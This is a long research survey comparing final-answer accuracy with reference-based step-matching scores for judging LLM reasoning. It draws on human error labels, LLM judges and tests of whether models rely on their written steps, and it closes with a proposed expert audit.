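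The experts' labels included almost no conceptual errors behind correct answers, so Gull and colleagues created some. They altered 120 clean responses. In 60 they changed one digit of an intermediate value, and in the other 60 they misstated a rule, criterion or formula but left the numbers unchanged. The inverted hydraulic radius is one of these misstatements. The automatic checks that use no LLM caught none of the 60 misstatements because they only use numbers.

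LLM judges did better, but not well. They saw each altered step and, separately, its original, and had to flag only the altered one.

| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Changed digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of the judges flagged an original step. The misstated rules are an artificial test, since a model that actually used the inverted formula would usually get a different number. They still show that accuracy and coverage can both miss an error that matters to anyone who wants to use the written solution. A student who copied the inverted formula into the next problem would get the wrong radius.

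### Changing the prompt and the reasoning effort

Coverage can also change when the same model answers the same questions under different conditions. Gull and colleagues turned on reasoning at medium effort for three models that do not reason by default.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.118 | +0.058 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +0.070 | +0.008 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.038 | +0.016 |

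All three models answered more questions correctly, but only GPT-5.4 mini's coverage of the reference milestones rose much. Gemma's accuracy rose seven points while its coverage barely increased. This can happen because correcting one late error can make an answer correct but may add only one milestone.

Supplying the governing equations had a different effect. On 405 problems, three models received the equations along with the question, with no extra data.

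| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.068 | +0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.009 | +0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.016 | +0.032 |

For gpt-oss-20b, the equations probably supplied knowledge it lacked, although part of its gain came from finishing more responses. The small changes in the other two models' accuracy are within chance. Their coverage still rose, and Gull and colleagues think the equations may have prompted them to write out more intermediate values. GPT-5.4 mini's coverage rose by more than the gap between Claude's and DeepSeek's coverage, so a gap of that size could come from how two models present their work.

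Human marking schemes create the same incentive. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) tests an agent on the International Physics Olympiad, where the official scheme awards points for many small steps. Essentially correct solutions skip some of these steps, so the agent was instructed to give as much detail as possible. It then skipped fewer steps but still skipped some, and the human graders chose not to deduct points for a gap that an expert could easily fill.

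## Both measures tested against human labels of reasoning

We can test both automatic scores against the judgement of people who read the steps of a solution and mark the errors. On school arithmetic, whether the final answer is correct seems to predict their judgement better than similarity to a reference solution does. On harder mathematics, a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the steps are sound.

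### Similarity scores and the errors people marked

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 automatic scores for written reasoning, several of which use a reference. Two of these are like step precision and step recall, but without a threshold for what counts as a match. For a model's step h and the reference steps rⱼ, let

a(h) = (1 + maxⱼ cos(h, rⱼ)) ÷ 2

and let a(r) be the same quantity for a reference step r compared with the model's steps. Then

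reasoning alignment = the average of a(h) over the model's steps

missing-step score = the lowest a(r) over the reference steps

Suppose a reference has three steps and a model writes two, which have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the first two reference steps, respectively. The highest cosine between either of the model's steps and the third reference step is 0.2. The model's reasoning alignment is (0.95 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.925, and its missing-step score is 0.60.

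Golovneva and colleagues first tested the scores on artificial errors. They altered half of a set of reference solutions, for example by deleting, repeating or negating a step or by changing a number, and checked whether each score could separate the altered solutions from the rest. On all six datasets, even ROUGE-L separated them perfectly for at least one kind of alteration. But the unaltered solutions were identical to the references, so they got the highest possible score, and almost any change lowered the score. A sound solution by a model will rarely have this advantage, because it will rarely repeat the reference word for word.

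On one set of mathematics problems, reasoning alignment hardly changed when a step was deleted, because each remaining step still had an exact match. The missing-step score detected every deletion but no repeated steps.

Five experts then marked errors in model-written solutions. Two of the datasets, GSM8K (200 labelled solutions) and e-SNLI (151), have written references. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain why. The experts worked from the problem and the model's text, so these labels are a fair test of similarity to a reference.

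Golovneva and colleagues measured agreement with Somers' D. Take every possible pair of one solution with a given error and one without it. Then

D = share of pairs in which the solution without the error scores higher − share in which it scores lower

A score that ranks pairs at random has a D of 0, and one that ranks every pair correctly has a D of 1. With no ties, a D of 0.6 means the score ranks 80% of pairs correctly. For overall quality, which the experts rated from 1 to 5, each pair consists of two solutions with different ratings. In each cell below, the first number is for GSM8K and the second is for e-SNLI.

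| Human label | ROUGE-L | Reasoning alignment | Missing-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.59, 0.23 | 0.71, 0.37 | 0.72, 0.31 |
| Missing step | 0.73, 0.63 | 0.85, 0.64 | 0.82, 0.62 |
| Contradicts the problem | 0.56, 0.08 | 0.71, 0.32 | 0.69, 0.14 |
| Faulty logic | 0.58, −0.35 | 0.66, −0.15 | 0.66, −0.14 |

On GSM8K, all three scores agree fairly well with every label, partly because the errors tend to occur together. The four most common kinds of error account for 252 labels on 200 solutions. A low score therefore suggests that a solution contains an error but doesn't identify which kind. For example, another ROSCOE score, designed to detect hallucination, had the highest correlation with missing steps (0.90).

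On e-SNLI, the scores detect missing steps but not faulty logic. ROUGE-L was higher, on average, for explanations with faulty logic, although only 17 explanations had this label. One reference explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." An explanation that left out "does not" both times would share most of the reference's words but reverse its logic.

The results also depend on the sentence encoder. Those in the table come from an encoder that Golovneva and colleagues did not train further. With the encoder they trained on reasoning problems, the missing-step score's correlation with overall quality on GSM8K was only 0.48.

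### The answer as a predictor

On GSM8K, none of ROSCOE's scores correlated above 0.32 with overall quality without a reference, while the best score with a reference reached 0.81. Some of this gain may come from the fact that an arithmetic reference contains the final answer.

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *New Evaluation, Library, and Analysis of Step-by-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested the answer as a predictor on what appear to be the same 200 solutions. The answer was wrong in 89% of the solutions that people judged faulty and right in 99% of those they judged sound. For a random pair of one faulty and one sound solution, this gives

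D = 0.89 × 0.99 − 0.11 × 0.01 = 0.88

This value, calculated here from the published rates, is higher than the value for any ROSCOE score, with or without a reference. The comparison is inexact because Hao and colleagues used a yes-or-no label, while ROSCOE's overall rating has five grades. Still, it gives little reason to prefer similarity to a reference over an answer check on problems this easy.

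### Graders that read the steps

Hao and colleagues describe two later methods that tried to judge steps without a human-written reference. ReCEval scores whether steps are correct and informative. SocREval asks GPT-4 to solve the problem first and then compare the solution being judged with its own, which serves as the reference. If GPT-4 gets the problem wrong, it is likely to reject a sound solution or miss an error that it also made. SocREval accepted only 24% of the solutions that people had judged sound on StrategyQA, and 29% on CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday common sense.

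Hao and colleagues' own method, AutoRace, uses references only during setup. For each task, GPT-4 compares four failed solutions with their references and identifies the mistakes. It then turns the mistakes into a list of general criteria, such as "ensure calculations are correct", and uses the list to grade new solutions.

The table shows how often AutoRace and the answer check agreed with people about whether a solution was sound. The fourth column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often a grader that called every solution faulty would agree with them.

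| Task | Answer check | AutoRace | Calling everything faulty | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% | 91% | 50% | about 10% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 94% | 85% | 79% | 0% |
| Word sorting | 94% | 86% | 89% | 33% |
| StrategyQA | 76% | 79% | 65% | 39% |
| CosmosQA | 67% | 78% | 83% | 67% |
| Logical deduction | 87% | 97% | 98% | 87% |

For GSM8K, the paper gives 16% in the last column, but its other figures imply about 10%.

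AutoRace beat the answer check on three of the six tasks, those where correct answers most often had faulty reasoning behind them. The answer check disagrees with people when the answer is right but the reasoning is faulty, or when the answer is wrong but people judge the reasoning sound. On GSM8K, it disagreed with people on only about 12 of the 200 solutions, while AutoRace disagreed with them on about 18. On the arithmetic task, all the answer check's disagreements came from solutions that people judged sound although their answers counted as wrong. Either the people missed an error or the answer check rejected a correct answer.

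AutoRace's three wins are also weaker than they look. On StrategyQA, its lead was about six solutions out of 200, which could be chance. On CosmosQA, people judged only 31 of 179 solutions sound, so a grader that marked every solution faulty would have done better than both methods. AutoRace recognised more of the faulty solutions than the answer check did (84% against 63%) but accepted far fewer of the sound ones (45% against 87%). Its result on logical deduction is better evidence, since it recognised 97% of the faulty solutions and accepted all the sound ones, though there were only six of those.

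The strongest reason to use such a grader is that it can find errors the answer check always misses. Averaged over the tasks, AutoRace flagged 70.4% of the solutions that reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bicycle trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The model's solution gave the distance between the stops as 20 + 15 = 35 miles, but then subtracted 35 from 60 and got 25, the correct distance. A sound solution could contain the same numbers, with 35 as the total distance before the first stop and after the second, so a milestone score could also miss the error.

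How reliable a flag is depends on how often correct answers have faulty reasoning. If 10 of every 100 correct answers on GSM8K have faulty reasoning and AutoRace catches 70% of them, it raises seven correct flags. It accepted 90% of sound solutions on this task, so it would also wrongly flag nine of the other 90, and most of its flags would be wrong. On StrategyQA, where 39 of every 100 correct answers have faulty reasoning and AutoRace accepted 72% of sound solutions, the same 70% catch rate would give about 27 correct flags and 17 wrong ones.

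A correct yes-or-no answer on StrategyQA can also reveal little about a model. When Hao and colleagues compared the leading models of early 2024 on this dataset, accuracy ranged only from 63% to 79%, but AutoRace accepted between 28% and 91% of each model's solutions and ranked the models in a completely different order. Hao and colleagues also found many of the questions ambiguous or too simple, and some of the reference reasoning flawed. AutoRace's ranking depends on GPT-4's judgement, though, and GPT-4 was one of the models near the top.

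### Correct answers on harder problems

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest set of human labels here. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first faulty step in each solution. They stopped there because it is often unclear whether a step that builds on an error is itself wrong.

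| Source of the problems | Solutions with correct answers | Share with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (school competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |

Lee and Hockenmaier cite the last figure in their survey. A wrong answer, by contrast, reliably indicated a faulty step at every level. In fewer than 1% of cases, the annotators found no error in a solution with a wrong answer, and Zheng and colleagues removed those solutions.

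A high rate of hidden errors does not by itself make accuracy a poor way to rank models. The share of all solutions that are sound is

sound share = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers with a faulty step)

If two models answer 60% and 50% of questions correctly, and half of each model's correct answers contain a faulty step, then they answer 30% and 25% of questions correctly without a faulty step. They rank in the same order as they do by accuracy. The order reverses if more than about 58% of the more accurate model's correct answers contain a faulty step while the other model's rate stays at 50%.

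Zheng and colleagues report that no model had a notably higher rate than the others, which suggests that such reversals were uncommon. But 500 solutions across 12 models is only about 42 each. With a rate near 50%, the margin of error for one model is about 15 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a difference large enough to reverse the order.

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that, on challenging problems, higher accuracy did not always come with better steps. Its method, ReasonEval, trains language models to rate each step for validity and redundancy. Separate ratings are useful because a redundant step can still be valid, whereas similarity to a reference penalises redundant and invalid steps alike. The accuracy finding is less direct evidence than the ProcessBench labels because it rests on ReasonEval's automatic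 ratings, although those ratings agreed with labelled data better than earlier methods did.

The rates in the table should not be applied to current models, which are far stronger than those in ProcessBench and can solve many of these problems reliably. The kind of error may also have changed. In EngTrace's expert study of newer models, nearly all the faulty steps in solutions with correct answers were calculation slips.

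*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the human labels to test models that check steps. It scores each checker by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones, so a checker that called everything faulty would get zero. A checker trained on many step labels had the best overall result. One trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" did very badly, which is further evidence that step labels are hard to replace.

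### How reliable the labels are

Finding errors in reasoning is slow, skilled work. Golovneva and colleagues turned to experts after crowd workers proved inaccurate, even though they were paid an average of more than $30 an hour. The experts took about two and a half minutes per solution.

Even experts disagree about hard problems. Each ProcessBench solution went to three annotators, then to a fourth and a fifth if necessary, until three agreed. The table shows how often the first three all agreed on the solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

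| Source | Final label: no faulty step | Final label: faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Agreement is lower for faulty solutions partly because the annotators had to choose the same step as the start of the error. Two people who both saw an error but chose different steps would count as disagreeing.

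Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution when no three of its five annotators agreed, which removed about 30% of all solutions. This could have a large effect on the rates above. If they also discarded 30% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, the true rate of faulty steps would be between 36% (0.7 × 51.8%), if all the discarded solutions were sound, and 66%, if all were faulty. Even 36% would be far above the rate for school arithmetic.

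ProcessBench counts both false statements and missing conditions or justifications as errors, so some of the 51.8% may be correct arguments with gaps, like the ones the physics olympiad graders chose not to penalise. The annotators did not record the type of error, so we cannot tell how many.

The annotators also knew the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues had planned for them to check the steps without solving the problem, but the annotators hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so they received the reference solution and answer. This probably made them better at finding real errors. It could also have made them more lenient with a solution that reached the right answer, or more suspicious of one that took another route. The instructions to check every step reduce but do not remove these risks.

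FinChain's experts also saw the reference, which may partly explain why their ratings of answers and reasoning agreed so closely. Researchers could measure the influence of knowing the answer by having two groups of experts label the same solutions, with the final answer and reference hidden from one group.

### Giving the answer to the model

In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models write faulty steps because they are unsure of the answer. They gave four models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same tasks with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

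In the first test, the models looked for errors in existing solutions from PRMBench, a benchmark for step checkers. The errors fell into three groups: redundant steps, invalid steps, and a mixed group that included missing conditions. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons (four models on three groups). With the answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was significantly better at finding redundant steps, but the effect was very small. This test measures how well a model checks steps, which may differ from how well it writes them.

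In the second test, the models wrote their own reasoning for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and Ling and colleagues scored it with ROSCOE. Giving the models the answer raised the scores of all four on CosmosQA and lowered them on GSM8K. Ling and colleagues attribute the rise on CosmosQA to the scoring, which compares the reasoning with text that includes the correct option. A model given that option tends to repeat it, which raises its score even if its reasoning is no better.

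The drop on GSM8K is just as hard to interpret. Ling and colleagues used four ROSCOE scores that need no reference. One, "faithfulness", measures how similar the steps are to the problem, two measure how much of the problem's information the steps use, and the fourth measures grammar. On ROSCOE's human-labelled GSM8K solutions, the first three scores' correlations with overall quality were between −0.06 and 0.10, and none was significant. The grammar score had a correlation of −0.13, so better solutions tended to score slightly lower. Most of Ling and colleagues' GSM8K scores also changed by only about 0.01.

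Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws come from the structure of the reasoning rather than from uncertainty about the answer. Their results show that having the answer did not consistently raise these scores or make the models better checkers. But the scores barely correlate with human judgments of arithmetic solutions, so the steps could have become better or worse without the scores changing much. To find out whether having the answer helped, experts would have to mark the errors in solutions written with and without it, not knowing which were which.

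## What drives the disagreements across the cases

The table below compares the six cases. Its last column gives the score favoured by independent evidence about the reasoning.

| Case | Source of the reference | Matching rule | Direction of the disagreement | Independent evidence | Score it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | A school publisher's lectures and explanations | Shared words; sentence vectors | The fine-tuned model matched far more, at about equal accuracy | Crowd workers' ratings | Not overlap; accuracy was level |
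| Logic puzzles and mazes | Program-written proofs; logs of a search algorithm | Formal check of each step | Right answers came with skipped steps or invalid traces | Logic: a looser check for any valid proof. Mazes: none | Logic: accuracy. Mazes: neither |
| FinChain | Programs reviewed by finance experts | Sentence vectors plus values within 5%; shared words | GPT-4.1 had more right answers, GPT-5 more overlap | Experts' ratings of 100 solutions | Accuracy, when experts graded the answers |
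| Clinical cases | Doctors' case reports | LLM judge looks for each reason | GPT-5 had more right diagnoses, MedGuideX-9B higher recall | Two physicians' comparisons on 30 cases | Recall, mainly for completeness |
| CRYSTAL | Four models that knew the answer | Cosine of at least 0.35 | GPT-5 had more right answers, GPT-5-mini a higher Match F1 | None for whole solutions | None |
| EngTrace | Programs certified by engineers | Values within 0.5%, then an LLM judge | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was first on accuracy and fifth on coverage, but not significantly | Experts' labels on 300 responses by other models | Accuracy, for soundness |

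Which score the evidence favoured depends on what the judges were looking for. The physicians mostly saw a difference in completeness, which is what recall measures. When experts judged whether the reasoning was sound, answer scores predicted their judgments very well. Gull and colleagues found that, in a random pair of one sound and one unsound response, the sound one had the higher answer score 97.4% of the time, counting ties as half. FinChain's experts showed a similar pattern, but this is not entirely separate evidence, because the two benchmarks share several authors and in both studies the same people graded the answers and the reasoning.

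### Twelve causes and their signs

A disagreement can arise in the reference, the matching, the model's text or the answer.

| Arises in | Cause | Case that shows it | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | One route among several | EngTrace: the vorticity solution that simplified first | An expert finds the unmatched steps valid |
| Reference | Excess detail | CRYSTAL: 31 steps for three shaded squares | The answer still follows without the unmatched reference steps |
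| Reference | Errors | *RusFinChain*: the wrong interest figure in its sample problem | Recalculating the reference gives a different value |
| Matching | Wording | ScienceQA: GPT-3's explanations | A paraphrase of the reference scores low |
| Matching | Step size | Logic puzzles: valid proofs that skip a hop | Splitting or merging sentences changes the score |
| Matching | Length | CRYSTAL: GPT-5's short solutions | The score is at the ceiling set by the step counts |
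| Matching | Blindness to a changed number or negation | CRYSTAL: the savings chart | Changing a figure or adding "not" leaves the score the same |
| Model's text | Unstated steps | EngTrace: GPT-5.4 mini, with and without equations | A different prompt raises the score but not accuracy |
| Model's text | Hidden reasoning | Clinical cases: DeepSeek-R1's thinking text and summary | The thinking text scores higher than the summary |
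| Answer | Guessing | Logic puzzles: true-or-false labels | Accuracy falls when the model must answer without options |
| Answer | Cancelling errors | School arithmetic modulo 23: a later multiplication by zero | The same method fails with new numbers |
| Answer | Grading mistakes | EngTrace: two forms of one cosine | A person accepts an answer that the checker rejected |

### References with too many steps or with errors

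Combining several solutions into one reference does not help a solution that takes a different route if that solution must then match all of them. CRYSTAL's software merged candidate steps when the cosine similarity of their vectors reached 0.45, so two wordings of the same idea could fall below that threshold and both stay in the reference.

Barrios and Jin also classed questions as easy, medium or hard partly by the number of reference steps, which averaged 8.6, 13.3 and 20.5 respectively. A five-step solution can therefore score at most about 0.74 against an easy reference of average length and 0.39 against a hard one, so lower scores on hard questions do not by themselves show worse reasoning.

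Approval by a language model is a weak guarantee that a reference is correct. In EngTrace, a majority of experts initially rejected 15 of the 147 templates that had passed a screen by three LLM judges. The experts may have rejected some of these because the problems were unclear or unrealistic rather than because the values were wrong.

### Changed numbers and negations

Sentence vectors mostly reflect a sentence's topic, so changing a number or adding "not" barely changes the vector. In CRYSTAL's savings-chart example, Gemma3-12B calculated an average of 9.5% instead of 6.294% and read one value as 13.5% instead of 5.633%. All six reference steps still had a match. The solution's answer was wrong, but its F1 was 0.857, higher than the average F1 of any of the 20 models tested.

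FinChain's averages also support this. BERTScore barely differed between the models, although their accuracy ranged from 24% to 85%. Raw BERTScore always falls in a narrow band, so its insensitivity to wrong values explains only part of this result.

Gull and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using the 60 responses in which they had misstated a rule but left the numbers alone. Among the evaluators they tried was one that pairs steps by their numbers and semantic similarity, then sends some of the unmatched steps to a panel of LLM judges. It caught only 9 of the 60 misstatements, and misstating a rule did not make a step more likely to reach the panel. Because this evaluator combines several methods, the result does not isolate the effect of the embeddings. A cleaner test would take pairs of steps that match, change one number or add a "not", and count how many pairs stay above the threshold.

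A judge that compares meanings can detect some reversals. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses from the abstracts of the original studies. They then repeated the task with the factual claims in the abstracts negated. LLM judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score fell from 3.16 to 1.01, and o4-mini's fell from 2.79 to 1.19. The conclusions presumably still covered the same treatments and diseases, so a score based mainly on subject matter would probably have fallen much less.

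### Work that the score does not see

Some models do most of their reasoning outside the scored text. In EngTrace, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used a median of 3,060 tokens per response and a median of 2,380 tokens for hidden reasoning. Qwen3-235B had no hidden reasoning.

This affects the errors a checker can find as well as the steps it can match. The arithmetic check found an average of 3.3 calculations to test per response from DeepSeek, 5.3 from Claude Sonnet 5 and 10.2 from Qwen. We can use these averages to estimate how often the check flagged each model's displayed calculations, assuming that flags are independent and that correct answers show a typical amount of arithmetic.

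| Model | Correct answers with a flag | Estimated flags per 100 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.3% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.2% | 2.6 |

Qwen's correct answers drew more flags than Claude's because Qwen showed more arithmetic. The amount of arithmetic doesn't explain DeepSeek's low flag rate, so its visible calculations probably had fewer errors, perhaps because it corrected them in its hidden reasoning.

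### Guesses and grading mistakes

Barrios and Jin partly attribute CRYSTAL's disagreements to guessing, since 36.4% of the questions are multiple-choice or have only two possible answers. Guessing can explain a right answer with bad reasoning, but it doesn't easily explain a rank reversal. If two models both guess whenever they cannot work out an answer, the better one stays ahead, though by a smaller margin. The order can change if one model guesses and the other declines to answer. If each works out half the answers to a set of four-option questions, the one that guesses the rest would get 62.5% right on average, and the one that declines would get 50%. This could have happened in CRYSTAL, because its prompt instructed models to answer "insufficient information" when a question was ambiguous. Counting the declined answers would show how much this affects the ranking.

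Grading mistakes can also lower the accuracy scores of sound solutions. In one EngTrace problem, a model answered y[n] = cos(πn/8), and the key had cos(15πn/8). These are equal for every whole number n, because 15π/8 is 2π − π/8, but the checker gave only partial credit. Pairs of experts reviewed 18 partial verdicts of this kind, making 36 judgments in total. They judged the answer fully correct in half of them and wrong in a quarter.

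### Whether the steps produce the answer

Two models that write the same words get the same reference-based score, even if they reached the answer in different ways. On ScienceQA, both systems wrote the answer first, so their explanations could not have helped them choose it, even if they matched the reference perfectly. A model that writes the steps first may still have recalled the answer and then written a standard derivation that leads to it.

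To test whether a model uses its steps, researchers change them and see whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models on up to six tasks. They split each response into sentences, removed one at a time, and asked the model for an answer based on the question and the remaining sentences. They also tried each sentence alone. Their two main measures are

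necessity = steps whose removal changes the answer ÷ all steps

sufficiency = steps that recover the answer on their own ÷ all steps

The table shows six of the models. The film reviews have only two possible labels, positive and negative.

| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% |
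| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces models that use their steps. The evidence at both ends of the table is too weak to support these conclusions as stated.

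Low necessity shows that a step is replaceable, not that the model didn't use it. The model still has the question, so it can work out the missing step again, perhaps in hidden reasoning. If a response contains two arguments that each lead to the answer, removing any one step will never change the answer, even if the model used both. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent arguments. But under their formula, k arguments limit necessity to at most 1/k, so 0.1% is compatible with any number up to 1,000, including two.

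The high values have a different problem, which is that many of o4-mini's replies may have contained no readable label and been counted as changes. Removing a sentence changed its answer 88.3% of the time, but picking a label at random would have changed it only about half the time. Given a single sentence and the review, it recovered its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would have done so about half the time. A model that cannot tell the labels apart should also score near 50%, so Kimi-K2.5's 3% accuracy on the reviews when asked to answer directly is suspicious for the same reason. So is the 0% it scored under stricter prompts, which Basu and Chakraborty took as evidence that Kimi cannot answer without writing steps.

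Extraction errors affected at least one result. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the software that read Claude's answers on a news classification task, Claude's measured accuracy rose from 27% to 86% and its measured necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models rely more on their written steps when they cannot recall the answer. Resck and colleagues gave four small open models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, replaced one word of the model's reasoning with its antonym, and measured the probability of the original answer. On questions that mainly need knowledge, the replacement shifted that probability for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. They found no such trend on questions that mainly need reasoning.

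Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were usable, compared with 97% of the English ones, so the usable answers cover different sets of questions in the two languages. But the pattern held for knowledge questions with valid answers in both languages, where the error changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer nine times. A model may therefore depend on its reasoning steps in one language and hardly use them in another, even if the steps match the reference equally well in both.

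In the maze experiments, Stechly and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on swapped traces, solved 98.0% of the Wilson mazes without writing a single valid trace. When trained on paths alone, it solved 99.7%, so solving these mazes did not require a trace.

### Where the cases differ

Exact values give more reliable matches than embeddings. On EngTrace's 300 labelled responses, the experts agreed with 92.7% of the milestones that value matching alone credited. In CRYSTAL's sample, which contained more difficult pairs than usual, a person accepted only 70% of the matches. But exact values do not help with alternative routes, and the valid vorticity solution still got only a third of the credit.

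Accuracy and the reference-based score also rank models more similarly in EngTrace than in CRYSTAL. The rank correlation that Gull and colleagues report implies that the two measures put about 15% of model pairs in opposite order. In CRYSTAL's published results, they do so for 49 of 190 pairs, or 26%, but the penalty for short solutions may account for much of the difference.

A right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning when the model had to compute it than when it could have guessed. Faulty steps rarely lead to an exact number such as 315.25, while a guess between "true" and "false" is right half the time. In the human labels discussed earlier, right answers came with faulty reasoning far more often on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions than on school arithmetic. This was also common on olympiad-level problems, so difficulty matters too.

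Guessing mainly affects weak models. On four-option questions, a model that works out 10% of the answers and guesses the rest gets 69% of its right answers by luck. For a model that works out 90%, the share is under 3%.

When models are close to the accuracy ceiling, small differences in style can decide the ranking. Xie and colleagues' FinChain results include 11 models with accuracy above 80% and 14 below 70%. Accuracy and ChainEval give opposite orders for 17 of the 91 pairs among the 14 weaker models, and for 44 of the 54 pairs among the 11 stronger models that differ in accuracy. No pair with one model from each group is reversed.

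The stronger models are within 4.4 points of each other on accuracy and 2.2 on ChainEval, so many of these reversals could be due to chance. But if the two scores were unrelated, they would be expected to disagree on about half the pairs. They disagree on more than that, which suggests a systematic difference in how the models write. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini have the lowest accuracy of the 11 but the highest ChainEval scores, and their ROUGE-L scores are also well above the rest.

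## How to decide which measure to trust

Which score to trust depends on the claim it has to support. Final-answer accuracy is enough for someone who only wants to know how often a model gets the load on a beam right, but not for someone who plans to teach from its solutions.

| Claim | Score that bears on it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are right | Final-answer accuracy | Lucky guesses and grading mistakes |
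| The solutions are sound | Share of solutions with a right answer in which experts or a formal check find no faulty step | Usually the labels; accuracy is a rough substitute when answers are hard to guess |
| The model follows a required method | Step recall or milestones, with a reference that sets out that method | Whether the matching steps are true |
| A reader can check the work | Step recall, and a trial with readers | Whether the steps shown are the ones a reader needs |

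Of these claims, only the claim that a model followed a required method justifies taking credit away from a valid alternative route. For example, an exam question may demand a proof by induction, or a hospital may want its own protocol followed. Lee and Hockenmaier call the relevant property "utility", and one meaning they give it is progress along a known correct solution.

Whether a reader can check a solution depends on what Lee and Hockenmaier call "coherence". If a solution adds 42 to 16 without explaining where the 42 came from, the step may be valid, but a reader can't confirm it. How much a solution has to spell out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier found that annotators in one project marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary, while those in another did not. A direct test of whether readers can check solutions would be to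 give them solutions with known errors and count the errors they find.

### Tests a reference-based score should pass

Researchers can test a reference-based score on solutions whose quality they already know. For each test question they need a paraphrase of the reference, a sound solution by another route, and a copy of each with one planted error. The score passes on a question if

lowest score of a sound version − highest score of a faulty version > 0

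In the cookie problem at the start, ROUGE-L gave 0.30 to the sound solution by the other route and 0.95 to the one with the late slip, a difference of −0.65. The difference is −0.33 for step precision and −1 for the milestone score, so all three measures fail because they score the flawed solution higher. If the claim is about a required method, the solution by the other route should be left out of the sound versions. With 50 questions, the pass rate has a margin of error of up to 14 points, which is small enough to distinguish a measure that usually passes from one that usually fails.

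Planting errors takes care. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed proofs from the reference solutions to six olympiad problems. They drew a target grade for each proof and inserted errors that should lose the corresponding points. Two experts then graded the proofs on a scale of 0 to 7. Their grades were identical for 58% of the proofs and within one point of each other for 85%. A language model can plant the errors with less human work. In a sample of 50 proofs made this way, the experts' grade was within one point of the intended grade for about 83%, so a person should still check some of them.

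The errors should include changed numbers, reversed negations and misstated rules that don't change any numbers. They should be added to the paraphrases and alternative routes, not to copies of the reference, which is where ROSCOE's tests put them.

The effect of length on a score needs a separate test. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a language model pad the worse of two answers and measured how consistent a judge's verdicts were. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% when it reasoned before deciding. Researchers can test a reference-based score in a similar way by adding true but useless steps to a solution, removing unnecessary ones, and checking whether the score changes. For F1 under one-to-one matching, they should also report the highest score the step counts allow, since this limit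 explained most of CRYSTAL's reversals.

Finally, the score should be well above its chance floor, the score a solution gets when compared with the reference for a different question of the same type. Each model needs its own floor, since a model that writes more numbers or sentences will match more of them by accident. If the gap between two models' scores is no larger than the gap between their floors, it may not come from their reasoning.

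### The audit

People have to read some solutions to find out which of two models produces sound solutions more often, because passing these tests does not show this. The two scores can help them choose which ones to read.

1. For every question, record whether the answer was right and whether the match was high or low, with the same cut-off for all models.
2. Draw a random sample from each of the four cells for each model.
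3. Have experts mark the faulty steps without seeing either score or the model's name.
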